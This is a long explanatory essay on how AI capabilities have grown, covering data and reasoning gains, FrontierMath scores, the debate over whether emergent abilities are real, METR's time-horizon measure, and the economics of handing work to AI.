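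Some of the progress also came from better data. In the Dwarkesh Podcast's *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, Patel and Han (2026) combined model designs and public datasets from 2019 to 2025 and trained small models on each combination. Better data cut the compute needed by a factor of 12, and better designs by only 3.7. Patel and Han warn against concluding that design mattered little, because much design research has gone into making it possible to scale up at all, for example by stopping large training runs from becoming unstable or running out of memory. Such work hardly shows up in experiments on small models.

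### When a new method changed the pace

The best evidence that scale alone hasn't given AI its new abilities is that progress has been faster since reasoning models arrived in September 2024. Two years at the new rate of 14 points a year on Epoch AI's capability index add 28 points, which would take ordinary models, at 6 points a year, more than four and a half years. Growth in training compute did not speed up in 2024, so the change in method probably explains the faster progress.

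According to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025), OpenAI trained GPT-5 with less compute than its predecessor, GPT-4.5, yet GPT-5 was more capable. The company used a smaller model and put more effort into post-training. But the experiments behind GPT-5 probably took more compute in total. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024 and projected about $9 billion for 2025.

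Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that reasoning improved models as much as a tenfold increase in pretraining compute would have. At fivefold growth a year, developers would have reached that increase in about seventeen months anyway, so someone who believes in scale could argue that reasoning is worth only a limited amount of compute. But the estimate comes from particular benchmarks, and a model without reasoning might not solve the same research problems even with ten times the compute.

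Since reasoning takes a lot of computation, the new method gave developers another way to use scale rather than replacing it, which fits Sutton's argument well. Ilya Sutskever, a co-author of AlexNet and a cofounder of OpenAI, emphasizes ideas more. *Highlights from Ilya Sutskever's November 2025 interview* (2025) reports his view that 2012 to 2020 was an age of research, 2020 to 2025 an age of scaling, and 2026 the start of another age of research.

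### A test from mathematics

Mathematics is a good test of a new ability because a correct answer to a hard problem is difficult to fake. FrontierMath is a set of original problems that Epoch AI commissioned from mathematicians. A typical problem takes a specialist several hours, and the hardest, in Tier 4, take days.

When Epoch AI launched Tier 4 of its FrontierMath mathematics benchmark in July 2025, the best score was about 5%, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026). That is two or three of the 48 problems Epoch AI kept private. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* reports 13% for GPT-5 Pro that autumn, and Google's Gemini 3 Pro reached 19% in November. In September 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* (2026) reported that the new model scored 97.6%, or 40 of 41 problems.

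The first and last scores come from different versions of the test. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* explains that a revision in June 2026 corrected 12 faulty problems and removed 7 others. The revision cannot account for most of the rise. Even if the best model of July 2025 had solved three sound problems and would also have solved all 12 corrected ones, it would have scored only 37%. Models could also do more work on each problem after November 2025, when the token limit per problem rose tenfold, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)*.

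Another concern is that OpenAI paid for the benchmark and had access to 28 of the 48 private problems, with solutions. Epoch AI held back the other 20, and it removed seven problems when it revised the benchmark. Even if all seven were held-back problems, 13 of those remained. GPT-6 Astra missed only one problem in the whole set, so if the revision didn't change which problems OpenAI could see, the model would have solved at least 12 that OpenAI had never seen.

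AI has also solved problems that no one had solved before. In May 2026 an internal OpenAI model disproved Paul Erdős's 1946 conjecture about how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart, as The Decoder reported in *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning* (2026). By July a counterexample found with Anthropic's Fable had disproved the Jacobian conjecture, a famous claim in algebra, in three or more dimensions. Terence Tao (2026), in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample*, judged that brute force was highly unlikely to have found it. GPT-6 Astra helped to prove that infinitely many pairs of primes lie at most 186 apart, improving on the previous best bound of 240. In November 2026 mathematicians obtained a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, perhaps the most famous open problem in mathematics, with the help of AI.

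Solving research problems that mathematicians had failed to solve for decades is a new ability, and AI gained it without a thousandfold increase in training compute. Growth of 5-fold a year would have multiplied the training compute of frontier models by about 6.5 from July 2025 to September 2026. Ho's best guess is that better methods multiply effective compute by a further ten each year, which would have brought the total increase to about 96-fold over those fourteen months. If methods contributed 50-fold a year, the top of his range, the total would have been about 630-fold.

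AI went from failing almost all of these problems to solving nearly all of them. A 6.5-fold increase in training compute probably did not produce that change by itself, so scale alone is a poor explanation. Longer reasoning may account for part of the change, because it uses compute that the training figures leave out. Even counting better methods, the overall improvement was smaller than a thousandfold, so the result also counts against the view that a thousandfold improvement would bring only more of the same.

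The 6.5-fold figure also describes a trend, not any particular model. OpenAI told reporters that GPT-6 Astra came from its largest training run so far, on more than 100,000 chips, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* cites leaked data that put GPT-4 on about 25,000 older chips for 90 to 100 days. Chip counts alone do not determine compute, which also depends on how long the chips ran and how efficiently.

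OpenAI credits GPT-6 Astra to advances in pretraining, reinforcement learning and alignment (making a model behave as people intend), but does not say how much each contributed. Leading laboratories generally do not publish such breakdowns. In 2020, OpenAI released results for eight sizes of GPT-3, which let outsiders see the effect of size alone. It has not published a comparable set of results for GPT-6 Astra.

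## Do new abilities appear suddenly, or only seem to?

When developers test several sizes of one model, scores on some tasks stay flat as training compute increases and then climb steeply. Since 2022 researchers have argued about whether the climb reflects a real change in the models or only a strict way of scoring their answers. The dispute matters for a thousandfold gain because a forecaster who sees only the flat part can't tell how far away the climb is.

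### Flat, then steep

Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) gave the usual definition in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*: an ability is emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it. They added that such an ability therefore can't be predicted by simply extrapolating from the smaller models' results. From published results, they identified tasks on which scores stayed close to random guessing until training compute reached a certain level, then rose well above random guessing.

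| Task | Model | Training compute where scores rose (operations) |
|---|---|---|
| Adding and subtracting three-digit numbers | GPT-3 | 2.3 × 10<sup>22</sup> |
| The same kind of arithmetic | Google's LaMDA | about 10<sup>23</sup> |
| MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects | GPT-3 | 3.1 × 10<sup>23</sup> |
| Answering trick questions truthfully | DeepMind's Gopher | 5.0 × 10<sup>23</sup> |
| Telling whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences | Google's PaLM | 2.5 × 10<sup>24</sup> |

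GPT-3 did no better than chance on the word-meaning test in the last row. This result misled its developers, who suspected the problem was that the model reads text in only one direction. They suggested training a model of similar size that reads in both directions. PaLM also reads in only one direction, but it used about eight times as much compute as GPT-3 and scored above chance.

Some techniques also worked only on large models. Asking a model to write out its reasoning before answering worked better than asking for the answer directly, but only above about 10<sup>23</sup> training operations. Training models to follow instructions made those with 7 × 10<sup>21</sup> operations or fewer worse at new tasks, so a researcher who tried it on a small model would have dropped the idea.

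Wei and colleagues expected better data to lower these thresholds, and it did. Meta's LLaMA-13B later beat GPT-3 on the MMLU benchmark with less compute.

### One wrong digit

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argue in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that the models improve smoothly and the scoring makes the improvement look abrupt.

Suppose a task has *n* steps, a model gets each step right with probability *p*, and a mistake on one step has no effect on the others. The model gets the first step right with probability *p*, the first two with probability *p* × *p*, and so on, which gives

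$$P(\text{all } n \text{ steps right}) = p^n$$

If only a perfect answer earns credit, the score depends on *p* like this:

| Success on each step | 1 step | 10 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 90% | 35% | 0.003% | effectively 0 |
| 0.99 | 99% | 90% | 37% | 0.004% |
| 0.999 | 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 37% |

On a 100-step task, a model that improves from 90% to 99% accuracy per step goes from one success in about 38,000 attempts to more than one in three. On a one-step task, the same improvement raises the success rate only from 90% to 99%. The calculation is approximate, as Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledged, because mistakes are not independent. A model that corrects its own mistakes will do better than the calculation predicts.

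"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" tested whether apparent jumps in ability come from how answers are scored, using the GPT-3 family's answers to two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition problems. When each answer was marked right or wrong, accuracy on the longer answers jumped with model size. When the same answers were scored by how many digits someone would have to insert, delete or change to correct them, the models improved smoothly. With more test questions, even the small models, which had seemed unable to do the arithmetic at all, got a few right.

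Next they looked at BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tests. Over 92% of the jumps Wei had listed there appeared under just two scoring rules, one that requires an exact match and one that gives a multiple-choice question full marks or none. The researchers also produced a jump deliberately, using small networks that copy images. The error fell smoothly as the networks got larger, but when the researchers counted only images copied to within a chosen error, the ability seemed to appear suddenly.

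Wei and colleagues had partly anticipated this. On six of their tasks, they found that loss was already improving in models whose accuracy had not changed. But they thought strict marking did not fully explain the jumps, because scores also jumped on multiple-choice tests, where the model does not have to produce a long answer that a single mistake would make wrong.

A multiple-choice question can still hide progress. *From Approximation to Emergence* describes a hidden score that rises smoothly with scale, while the mark changes from 0 to 1 when the score passes a cutoff. For example, a model's answer goes from wrong to right if its confidence in the correct option rises from 24% to 28% and the other three options split the rest equally. This explains a sudden jump on one question well. However, the average on an exam with thousands of questions will jump only if many of them reach their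 cutoffs at about the same scale, and the marking rule doesn't explain why they would.

Stanford HAI quotes Schaeffer as saying that the mirage "only exists because of the programmers' choice of metric". The paper is more cautious. Its list of limitations says that language models may well have emergent abilities, and that only some of the claimed ones appear to be mirages.

### Jumps that survive smoother scoring

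Several later studies used smoother scores and still found sharp changes. The 2025 survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* argues that jumps remain on tasks such as modular arithmetic and transcribing phonetic symbols, whatever the measure. It also objects to the statistic that Schaeffer and colleagues used to detect jumps in BIG-Bench, because four models scoring 5%, 10%, 20% and 90% would fall below the cutoff, though most people would call the last step a jump.

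In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) compared models by loss rather than size. They trained more than 30 models, from 300 million to 32 billion parameters, on the same mixture of English and Chinese text, and gave them 12 tests. Models with the same loss did about equally well, whatever their size. On eight of the tests, scores improved from the start as loss fell. The other four were MMLU, a Chinese exam, and school mathematics problems in English and in Chinese. On these, models did no better than chance until loss fell to about 2.2.

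Du and colleagues rescored the two exams with smoother measures. One was the probability the model gave to the correct option, which also stayed flat until loss fell to about 2.2. The other was the Brier score, which adds up the squared errors in the probabilities a model gives to all the options. Schaeffer and colleagues had used it to make LaMDA's jumps disappear. In Du's experiment it improved before the threshold, but without any gain in knowledge. With four options, a model that always picks A with complete confidence scores 1.5 on average (lower is better). One that gives every option 25% scores 0.75, though it is no better at identifying the correct answer. A smooth curve can therefore mislead too, by showing improvement when a model has learned nothing more about the subject.

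Du and colleagues found that scores climbed gradually once loss fell below 2.2, which is closer to a bend in the curve than a sudden jump. The 2.2 threshold applies only to their text and their way of dividing it into tokens. They did not claim that lower losses would bring further thresholds.

In *U-Shaped and Inverted-U Scaling Behind Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wu and Lo (2024) found that an average score can stay flat while scores on easy and hard questions change. They sorted MMLU's 14,042 questions into ten groups by difficulty and compared 56 models. As models got larger, their scores on the hardest questions fell and then rose, while their scores on the easiest questions rose, fell and rose again. Over the middle range of model sizes, the two trends cancelled out, so the overall score hardly changed. It rose sharply once scores on both groups were improving.

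One of the hard questions asks where heat "doesn't flow from", according to the second law of thermodynamics. The correct answer is from cold to hot without external energy. On average, small models gave this answer a probability of only 18%, and gave 29% to the answer that would be right without the word "doesn't". A model that has learned some physics but overlooks the negation does worse than one that guesses, so more training can lower the score before raising it.

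### The same model, trained again

Developers usually train one model at each size because large training runs are expensive. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained small models hundreds of times. The copies had the same design and training data but started from different random parameter values.

One task trained models to add numbers of up to 35 digits, then tested them on 40-digit numbers. At the smallest sizes, no copy could add the longer numbers. At three layers, or at two attention heads (the parts that fetch information from earlier tokens) per layer, some copies suddenly could. From there on, the copies fell into two groups, one that had learned the general method and one that had not, with few in between. The share that had learned it rose gradually as the models grew.

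A researcher who trains only one model at each size gets a single random draw from each of these mixtures. If the small model comes from the failing group and the next one from the successful group, the plot shows a jump. The same experiment with different random starts can produce a smooth line. Zhao and colleagues still found the two groups when they replaced right-or-wrong marking with the highest loss on any token in the answer, so strict marking did not create them.

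The team could not afford to train large language models 80 times, so it took two models from the Chinese company Alibaba, randomly reset part of the last layer, and trained them further. When a tenth of the new training data came from MMLU-style questions, the copies with 0.5 billion parameters split into those that gave valid answers and those that almost never did, while all the copies with 1.5 billion parameters learned to answer. However, much of that split reflects whether a model learns the format of a multiple-choice test, which is a modest ability.

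If large models behave the same way, an ability that first appears at some scale may have been possible with considerably less compute, and a developer who repeated a smaller training run might have found it. One model's failure would also be weak evidence that the model was too small.

### When partial credit is worth nothing

Another weakness of smooth scores is that people often have no use for a nearly correct answer. If a sum comes to 4,218, the answers 4,219 and 9,218 each need one digit changed, so the digit-counting measure rates them equally, but an accountant could use neither. Similarly, one false step invalidates a proof, and one wrong digit in an account number keeps a payment from reaching the right person.

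Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledged that the best measure arguably depends on what people want, and they knew of no study of whether people's own judgments have such cutoffs. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) similarly argues that the question is partly what a score means for real mastery of a task. Exact marking makes sense for arithmetic, and users would experience the jump it shows. For translation, a gradual measure describes the experience better because readers can tolerate a clumsy word.

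### Two jumps with a known mechanism

The argument over scores is about behaviour seen from outside. In a few small networks researchers have worked out what changes inside.

The first is grokking, in which a network memorises its training examples and only much later learns the rule behind them. Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) reported it in *Grokking*. They trained one small transformer on division modulo 97, arithmetic in which numbers wrap around after 96 as hours do on a clock. It trained on half of the possible equations and was tested on the rest. Within 1,000 steps, it answered the training equations almost perfectly. On the test equations, it showed very little sign of progress until 100,000 steps and came close to perfect only near a million.

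With the network and data unchanged, about a thousand times as much training turned a memorised table into a general method. Anyone who stopped at 10,000 steps would have concluded that the network could only memorise. On a more complicated formula, though, the network did not get beyond memorising in the time allowed, even with 95% of the equations to learn from.

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) took such a network apart in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*. Theirs had one layer and learned addition modulo 113 from 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. They found that it turns each number into an angle on a circle, so that adding two numbers becomes one rotation followed by another. For each possible answer *c* to *a* + *b*, it computes

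$$\cos\big(w(a+b-c)\big), \qquad w = \frac{2\pi k}{113}$$

which is largest when *c* is the correct answer. It does this with five values of *k* and adds up the results. A wrong answer may come close to the maximum for one value of *k*, but not for all five. When the researchers removed the five frequencies, the network fell to chance. When they removed all the others, it got slightly better.

This let them watch the method form, by tracking how well the network would do with only the five frequencies and how well it would do without them. Both measures changed steadily long before the test score moved. The network first memorised the examples, then built up the circular method alongside the memorised answers. The training procedure penalised large parameter values, and this penalty eventually removed the memorised answers. The test score rose sharply only during that removal, when the general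 method was already in place.

So the jump in the score was real, but the change that caused it was gradual. Researchers could measure that change only because they already knew how the network worked, and nobody understands a leading language model that completely. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) develops a mathematical theory of the whole course of grokking, but only for two-layer networks. The delay also depends on the training setup. Liu, Michaud and Tegmark report in *Omnigrok* (2022) that they produced grokking on images, language and molecules, and removed it from the arithmetic tasks where it first appeared.

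The other case is induction heads, which occur in language models of ordinary design. An induction head lets a model continue a pattern from earlier in the text. If an unfamiliar name such as "Orla Venn" appears early in a story and "Orla" comes up again, the model can predict "Venn". Two attention heads in different layers do this together. The first attaches to each token a record of the token before it. The second searches the earlier text for a token whose record matches the current token, finds "Venn", and raises its probability. This works for any pair of tokens, even random ones, so it does not rely on a stored list of common phrases.

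Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, followed 34 transformers through training. In every language model with more than one layer, induction heads formed during a short period early in training. The models acquired most of their ability to use earlier text to predict later text in the same period. The researchers measured this ability by comparing the loss on the 500th token with the loss on the 50th. The change appeared as a bump in the training loss, which is a continuous measure, so all-or-nothing scoring cannot explain it. When the researchers altered the models' design so that the heads formed at a different time, the ability improved at that time instead. Disabling the heads in small models removed much of the ability. For large models, the evidence is mostly that the heads and the ability appear together.

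*What needs to go right for an induction head?* (2024) found the same thing in a small network that had to label an item using examples in its input. At first the network chose at random between the two labels in those examples. Then its loss dropped suddenly to almost zero and its accuracy reached 99.99%, just as the induction circuit formed.

In both cases, the jump happens while one model trains, not between a smaller model and a larger one. Still, a one-layer model cannot form this kind of induction head, however long it trains, because the second head needs the first one's output. Adding a second layer, which is far less than a thousandfold increase, makes the new mechanism possible.

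Induction heads may also explain some of the other jumps, because they are a candidate mechanism for learning from examples in a prompt, which GPT-3 did far better than smaller models. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* quotes a study by Lu and others, which concluded that supposedly emergent abilities come from this kind of learning combined with memory and knowledge of language. On this account, many apparently new abilities are one ability applied to many tasks. There are then fewer separate surprises, though the model can still do all the tasks.

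### What should count as emergence?

Krakauer and colleagues think the debate uses the word "emergence" too loosely. In their view, a surprising score or a sudden improvement is not enough. A computer program may do nothing useful until its author writes the last few lines, and then work perfectly, but nobody would call that emergence. Emergence can also be gradual, as long as the change allows a simpler description of the system.

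They list five conditions, of which at least some should hold:

- More components lead to a new internal organisation that has a simpler description.
- The change resembles a phase transition.
- The system uses compressed internal representations.
- It finds new building blocks for encoding what it has learned.
- What it learns on one task carries over to different tasks.

Judging these requires looking inside the model. Krakauer and colleagues also point out that a language model takes in an enormous amount of human knowledge, unlike the simple molecules physicists study. If training has in effect programmed an ability into the model, they see little reason to call it emergent.

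Their best-known example is OthelloGPT, a transformer trained only on lists of legal moves in the board game Othello. Researchers found that it had formed an internal representation of the board, which looks like the kind of compressed model they ask for. But researchers later described that representation as a large collection of rules of thumb, and Krakauer and colleagues considered the evidence incomplete. Nanda's network seems a stronger candidate for such a model, since it replaced thousands of separate sums with rotations at five frequencies.

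*Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) reports that several continuous measures, including word length and vocabulary use, jump together in a small model. It interprets this as a sign of real reorganisation, though it doesn't fully explain the mechanism. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) recommends checking whether a claimed jump persists when the scoring rule, the subset of questions or the prompt changes, and whether anyone can find a mechanism behind it. Few of the jumps on Wei's list have been through all four checks.

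These standards are useful for understanding models, but someone who wants to know what a larger model can do may not need them. Engineers replaced their slide rules with pocket calculators, even though a calculator fails most of the five conditions.

### Could anyone have predicted GPT-3's arithmetic?

GPT-3's accuracy at adding three-digit numbers was 1% with 6 billion parameters, 8% with 13 billion and 80% with 175 billion, according to figures that Krakauer and colleagues cite. No one had tested a model between the last two sizes, and the larger one took about 13 times as much compute, so the apparent jump from 8% to 80% may have been a gradual rise.

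The formula from Schaeffer and colleagues allows a rough check. Loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that a model gives to the correct token, so the negative logarithm of *p*<sup>*n*</sup> is the total loss over the whole answer. This total is 4.6, 2.5 and 0.22 for the three models. Between the first two, it fell 1.8-fold while model size grew 2.2-fold. If that relationship had continued, the largest model's accuracy would have been about 72%, or between 63% and 81% allowing for rounding in the 1% figure. Its actual accuracy was 80%.

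Someone with results from the two smaller models could therefore have made a close prediction. But this calculation has the benefit of hindsight, rests on only two points, and requires results for addition itself. Someone who instead assumed that the loss on sums would fall no faster than the part of the loss on ordinary text above its floor, at the corrected Chinchilla rate, would have predicted about 20%. The calculation would also have been impossible if the small models had scored zero. A model that gets one sum in 10,000 right will almost always score zero on a test of 100 questions, which is why the extra test questions made such a difference to Schaeffer and colleagues.

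Wu and Lo tried a more general method. Using only models from before the jump, they fitted separate curves to easy and hard questions and averaged the two. On three tests, this predicted the rise better than the standard method of fitting a single S-shaped curve to the overall score. However, they chose the types of curve after seeing the pattern, so a proper test would be to predict a jump that has not happened yet.

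The model with 6 billion parameters got one sum in 100 right, and the one with 175 billion got four in five right. The dispute over emergence is about whether people could have predicted this by extending the old trend. Even if they could have, the later model could still do something that the earlier one could not.

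## When does a gradual gain change what AI can be used for?

A model can gain an ability long before anyone relies on it. GPT-3 got about four in five three-digit sums right, which is still too many errors for doing accounts. Whether people put AI to a new use depends on how often it succeeds, what it costs and whether the other steps in the work can keep up. Gradual improvement in any of these can change what AI is used for quite quickly.

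Looking carefully at a picture used to be a fairly useful way to tell whether AI made it, but a series of small improvements in image quality has made it almost useless. Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, a running list of the group's findings, reports that American adults correctly identified images from early versions of the image generator Midjourney as AI-generated about 71% of the time. For models released since 2025, the figure is 54%, close to chance.

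### How long a task can AI finish?

The time horizon is the best-known measure for work that takes longer than a single answer. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI, introduced it in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, using a 50% success rate.

METR pays professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity to do a set of tasks as fast as they can, and averages the times of those who succeed. Each AI model then attempts each task six times. METR fits a curve to the results:

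$$P(\text{success}) = \sigma\big(\beta\,(\log h - \log t)\big)$$

Here *t* is how long the task takes a person, *h* is the model's time horizon, β sets how steeply the chance of success falls as tasks get longer, and σ is the S-shaped function that also links capability to benchmark scores. When *t* equals *h*, the model has a 50% chance of completing the task.

The horizon measures how difficult a task is, not how long the AI works on it. Agents (models that use tools and act over many steps) typically finish several times faster than people. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* also explains that a thousand one-hour mathematics problems do not make a thousand-hour task, because they could be split among a thousand workers. A long task is more like repairing a complicated program in which each repair exposes a new fault. A thousandfold longer horizon is therefore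 different from doing a thousand times as many short jobs.

Lee (2026), in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*, gives METR's estimates for these models:

| Model | Released | Time horizon at 50% success |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 2022 | 30 seconds |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes |
| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours |

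From the first row to the last, the horizon grew about 1,440-fold in a little over three years, so by this measure AI has already improved a thousandfold. The exact factor is uncertain because Opus 4.6 solved some of METR's hardest tasks, leaving few that could show the limit of its ability. METR's interval for it runs from 5 to 66 hours, which would put the gain between 600-fold and about 7,900-fold. In May 2026 METR added Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, at about 16 hours, and warned that it could not reliably measure longer horizons with its tasks.

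The work that programmers give to AI has also changed. GPT-3.5 could supply a few lines of code, while a model with a 12-hour horizon can often do a job that would take a colleague all day. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026), the company's median researcher made only modest use of coding agents at the start of the year but was using more than $600 worth a day by mid-August. By October the figure was $2,400, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks*. OpenAI's staff are hardly typical, since few employers would pay that much, but their use grew much faster than the time horizon did over those months.

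METR (2026) puts the doubling time at 196.5 days over the whole record, which starts with models from 2019, and at 130.8 days since 2023. A thousandfold gain takes 5.4 years at the first rate and 3.6 years at the second. The rate is more certain than the individual time horizons. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, the blogger ErnestScribbler (2026) reworked the data to allow for errors in the human times, and the doubling time always changed by less than 10%, though the horizons could be too high or too low by a factor of 2.3.

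However, some tenfold gains in the length of task AI can complete are harder than others. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) estimates from the data how difficulty rises with task length, instead of assuming a straight line. Between about 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks were hardly more difficult for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold gains. Part of the past thousandfold improvement came from this easier range.

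In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus objects that succeeding half of the time is a low bar and that reliability has always been the main problem with generative AI.

METR's curve allows a rough answer. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, gives Mythos Preview's horizon at 80% success as 4 hours, a quarter of its horizon at 50%. On a curve with that slope, the odds of success are simply

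$$\frac{P}{1-P} = \frac{h}{t}$$

so a model has odds of 4 to 1 on a task a quarter as long as its horizon and 99 to 1 on a task a 99th as long. The table applies this to a 16-hour horizon and to one a thousand times longer, with 2,000 hours to a working year.

| Success rate required | Longest task now | Longest task after a thousandfold gain |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 16 hours | 8 years |
| 80% | 4 hours | 2 years |
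| 95% | 51 minutes | 5 months |
| 99% | 10 minutes | 4 weeks |

The last two rows go beyond what METR has measured, and METR would need many more tasks to check them. If they are roughly right, Marcus's objection greatly changes the starting point but not the factor of improvement. For a task of fixed length, a thousandfold longer horizon multiplies the odds of success by a thousand, so a 50% chance of success becomes about one failure in a thousand attempts.

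### When is it worth handing over the work?

Suppose a person could do a task in *t* hours, and checking an AI's attempt takes *v* hours. If the AI succeeds with probability *q*, and the person has to do the task from scratch whenever it fails, the expected time is *v* + (1 − *q*)*t*. Handing the task over saves time when

$$v < q\,t$$

The Remote Labor Index shows how quickly *q* can rise. Mazeika and colleagues introduced it in October 2025 to test AI agents on freelance projects that clients had paid for. It measures how often an agent's work is at least as good as a professional's. The best agent at the time scored 2.5%. In November 2026 Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2, and about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

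For a project that takes 40 hours, an AI with a 2.5% success rate is worth using only if checking its work takes less than an hour. At 41.3%, checking can take up to 16 hours. Many clients could judge a logo or a floor plan in much less time than that, but few could judge a large program. A success rate far above what one trade needs can therefore be too low for another.

Someone who cannot check the AI's work needs it to be much more reliable. If an undetected mistake does 100 times as much harm as a correct result does good, the AI has to be right more than 99% of the time to be worth using. Trying again doesn't always help. On tasks that took people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third and had mixed results on the rest. A user who does not know which group a task belongs to learns little from a second failure.

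Real work is also harder than METR's tasks. Naam, who argued earlier that steep computing costs would hold AI back, compared the benchmark with what OpenAI and Google have published about their own use of AI. At OpenAI, agents had an 80% success rate on tasks of about 16 minutes, after an adjustment in AI's favour for ambiguous requests and faulty tools. At Google, they reached that rate on tasks of about 9 minutes. Projections from the METR chart were 33 and 41 times as long, respectively.

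METR gives reasons to expect such a gap. Its tasks are self-contained, a computer can score them, and the people it times are as new to the problem as the AI is. An employee who knows the project works faster, so the same job would count as a shorter task if METR timed that employee. METR also found that agents do substantially worse when people judge the whole result than when a program runs tests on it.

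Multiplying 16 minutes by a thousand gives 267 hours, or nearly seven working weeks, which would still change most office jobs. More importantly, Naam finds that OpenAI's 80% horizon grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than the benchmark trend predicts. If he is right, performance on the benchmark could improve another thousandfold well before performance on everyday work does.

### When does a lower price open a new use?

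The 725-fold price drop that Roodman and Bye found for PhD-level science questions made some uses of AI practical but made no difference to others. Suppose a specialist who earns $60 an hour takes half an hour to answer such a question. That answer costs $30, while an AI answer cost about 30 cents in January 2025. AI was already 100 times cheaper, so the later fall in price did not change which was the better buy.

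The fall in price mattered for work that nobody would have paid a specialist to do. An agent that tries many approaches to a problem may need a thousand such answers. They would have cost $300 at the old price, enough to hire the specialist for five hours. They now cost about 40 cents, so a program can run such a search for a question of minor interest, or repeat it every night in case something has changed.

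Models that need less computing power can also run on cheaper machines. Epoch AI found that the best open models that fit on a consumer graphics card are a year or less behind the most capable models. A law firm that cannot send its clients' files to an outside company can use a model about as good as last year's best on a computer in its own office.

The price of a whole task can fall more slowly than the price of the text a model produces. *The Price of Progress* cites an estimate that the price per token at a given level of performance may be falling 10- to 1,000-fold a year. Reasoning models often write far more tokens before they answer, which uses up some of the saving. Even so, the growth in time horizons does not seem to depend on ever higher spending. When Redwood Research counted only successes that stayed under various limits on the ratio of AI cost to human cost, the horizon still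 doubled about every three months. Redwood cautions that AI may succeed mostly on the cheaper tasks of any given length.

METR has directly compared the cost of AI with the cost of human labor on one research task. In the NanoGPT speedrun, volunteers compete to train a small language model as fast as possible on standard hardware. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports METR's estimate that people need about 16 hours for each 1% gain in speed, or about $2,500 at $150 an hour. METR then gave six AI models up to $10,000 a run to improve on the state of the project in March 2026, and worked out the budget at which AI and people would achieve equal gains, which it calls the expenditure horizon. On a smaller budget, AI would achieve larger gains than people for the same money.

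The results ranged from $0 to $3,300. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 produced real gains of about 1% and 1.5%, and people would have charged about $3,750 for the larger gain. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 produced no gains that held up when METR checked them. A thousandfold price cut would have opened no new use for those two models, because their results had no value.

The price of AI also matters little once it is a small part of the total cost. Suppose an AI attempt costs $1, checking it costs $50 of someone's time, and two attempts in five succeed. Each success costs $127.50. If the AI becomes a thousand times cheaper, each success still costs about $125. A client who wants to save more has to reduce the cost of checking or the number of failures.

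### Why the slowest step sets the pace

Economists have two simple models of work in which one step can hold back all the others. Michael Kremer named the O-ring model, in 1993, after the rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle *Challenger*. If *q*<sub>*i*</sub> is the quality of step *i*, from 0 to 1, then the value of the result is

$$Y = q_1 \times q_2 \times \cdots \times q_n$$

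The qualities of the steps multiply, as they do in a long chain of steps within one answer, except that different people and machines may do the steps. If nine of ten steps have quality 0.99 and one has 0.5, the result is worth 0.46 of a perfect one. Making the nine good steps flawless raises that only to 0.50, while bringing the weak step up to 0.99 raises it to 0.90. Improving the steps left to people becomes more valuable as AI gets better at its own.

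A weak-link model applies the same idea to quantity or speed. If AI does a share *s* of the work *k* times as fast and the rest goes on at the old pace, the whole job speeds up by

$$\frac{1}{(1-s) + s/k}$$

| Share of the work that AI speeds up | Whole job, if AI is 10 times faster | Whole job, if AI is 1,000 times faster |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 times faster | 2.0 times |
| 90% | 5.3 times | 9.9 times |
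| 99% | 9.2 times | 91 times |
| 100% | 10 times | 1,000 times |

When AI does half the work, going from ten times faster to a thousand times faster adds little to the speed of the whole job. When AI does all the work, the same gain makes the job a hundred times faster. If AI is a thousand times faster, automating the last 1% of the work multiplies the speed of the whole job by eleven, though a count of automated tasks would show only a small increase. This calculation assumes that the remaining work cannot change. People can simplify it, skip it or find a substitute, so the calculation describes the first years after an improvement better than the long run.

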